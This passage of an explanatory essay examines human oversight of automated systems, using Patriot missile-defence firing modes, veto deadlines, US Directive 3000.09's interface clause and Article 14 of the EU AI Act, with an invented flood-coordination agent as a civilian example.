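The case for automatic firing is that a real missile may arrive while the operator is still deciding. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. More recently, U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports that US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian missile attack on Al-Udeid Air Base without casualties to either country's personnel. The statement does not mention which mode the crews used, so it supports missile defence more clearly than automatic firing.

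An invented example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people in a camp, an interceptor stops nine missiles out of ten, and a mistaken launch kills an aircrew of two. If *p* is the probability that the track is a real missile, firing saves 18*p* lives on average and kills 2(1 − *p*) people. The two are equal when *p* is 10%. Above that, a commander who had to decide at once would save more lives on average by firing, even if the track was probably an aircraft.

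That conclusion depends heavily on what else the track could be. If it might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the commander should fire only if *p* is above about 92%. The conclusion also depends on the commander having to decide at once. If another 20 seconds would settle the question and still leave time for an interception, waiting is clearly better.

Strict consent has never had a fair test on the Patriot in combat. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to work, but no more came during the campaign, so the rule was not tested against them. People can also make the wrong decision. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S.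 Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

### Setting the deadline for a veto

Barnes and colleagues describe a divided arrangement in which the operator's veto expires at a critical time limit. That limit should be based on the last moment at which launching an interceptor can still work. Suppose a missile will arrive 90 seconds after the alert and the interceptor takes 35 seconds to reach it at a safe distance. The system must launch by second 55, so an operator who needs 11 seconds to notice, understand and act has 44 seconds left for judgement.

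Commanders may also want time for a second interceptor in case the first misses. If that takes another 20 seconds, the deadline moves to second 35 and the time for judgement falls to 24 seconds. This improves the chance of stopping a real missile but removes 20 seconds in which someone might have recognised a friendly aircraft. A display should show a countdown to the deadline for each track, because an operator can't judge from a general warning that time is short whether a radio call is still possible.

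The arrangement fails when many missiles arrive together. If six arrive at once, an operator who needs three seconds to notice the alerts, then eight to understand and act on each, would need 51 seconds, not counting any time for judgement. Even Hawley, who distrusts the automatic mode, accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation. The operator could make the important choice earlier, by deciding when and for which area to switch that mode on, and could switch it off when the attack ends.

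Designers could also limit what the system may do when the countdown expires. For example, it might fire only at tracks moving faster than any aircraft can fly, and otherwise cancel the launch unless the operator consents. This could have saved the Tornado, but it would also let some slower missiles through. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18 if interference produced a false track at missile speed.

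### What US Directive 3000.09 requires of the display

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The National Academies committee cites the Congressional Research Service's interpretation that this can mean broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not real-time control. Switching on automatic mode for a particular attack could therefore count as exercising that judgment.

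The 2012 edition of the directive also allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. The directive therefore does not prohibit a system that fires unless a person vetoes it, even if it fires too fast for anyone to do so.

Barnes and colleagues quote the 2012 edition's interface clause, which has three parts. The Pentagon replaced that edition in January 2023 but kept the central requirement for human judgment. Designers should still take the clause's exact wording from the edition in force when they build the system.

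**The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators".** A designer could test this by pausing a simulation and asking the crew what the system will do next. If they cannot predict that making a launcher ready will fire it, the interface has failed. Because the requirement covers only trained operators, an army could blame the same failure on the training, so the test should use people who have had only the training that real crews will get.

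**It must "provide traceable feedback on system status".** For the Patriot, that would include the mode, each launcher's state, and who or what last changed them. The display should also show what these settings mean together, such as "will fire in 12 seconds unless stopped". However, the clause concerns the system's status, which a display could report accurately while showing a Tornado as a missile. To help the crew judge the target, designers would also have to show why the system classified it as it did, which the clause does not clearly require.

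**It must give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate functions.** The 2003 standby arrangement seems to meet this requirement poorly, because an order to prepare the launchers also activated firing. Separate controls for "ready" and "permit firing" would be clearer. Operators must also be able to stop a launch within the veto period, though the clause sets no time limit.

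Elsewhere, the 2012 edition requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request more input. This limits how long the weapon may continue an attack, but it does not guarantee the operator time to think.

Vague requirements for human control can become a formality. Hawley reports that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He says developers thought they met it by having a person at the console. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice.

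### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is more detailed, but the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exempts the Patriot, as well as the naval and convoy systems in military use. A drone planner built for an army would lose the exemption if a fire service used it for civilian rescues. Airline systems such as NASA's planner mainly come under aviation law.

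Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. The agent that helps the flood coordinator send out boats would probably qualify. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

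Providers must design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

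Article 14 then lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives ways the flood coordinator's display could help.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the display could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect faults | The missing readings from a river gauge, next to the forecast that depends on them |
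| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much | Exercises with wrong proposals, followed by each person's own catch rate |
| Interpret its output correctly | The earliest and latest likely flood times, and the evacuation deadline for each |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Manual planning, and a way to recall boats and buses |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A control that stops new orders but lets buses with passengers finish their journeys |

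The duty on automation bias is the easiest to meet formally. A warning on the start screen might make people aware of the bias, but they also need to catch errors, and most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did not. A provider that takes this duty seriously would measure how often overseers reject wrong output and change the display if they miss too much of it.

The duty to let people override an agent does not generally require the agent to get their consent before it acts. An agent that sends the boats unless the coordinator objects could comply if the objection works in practice. Since Article 14 requires effective oversight, a regulator could reasonably argue that a two-second veto during a phone call fails the test. The provider could answer that the coordinator had a clear button and the right to press it, and the text sets no minimum time that would settle the dispute.

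Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because one person's answer can sway the other's. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, two batteries and a command centre all confirmed the same mistake because each report strengthened confidence in the others. A display for two reviewers should therefore hide each person's answer until both have decided.

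A separate article of the Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act does not limit how many other tasks an overseer may have, so a town could argue that it had met this requirement while also making the coordinator answer calls from the hospital and the mayor.

Neither the directive's interface clause nor Article 14 sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum workload or an acceptable rate of missed errors. A buyer can set these limits in the contract. For a missile-defence console, the buyer might require that 95% of trained operators can stop a false launch at least five seconds before the deadline, while answering radio calls and after two uneventful hours on watch. The supplier would then have to show that operators can use the veto under roughly the conditions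 they would face in service.
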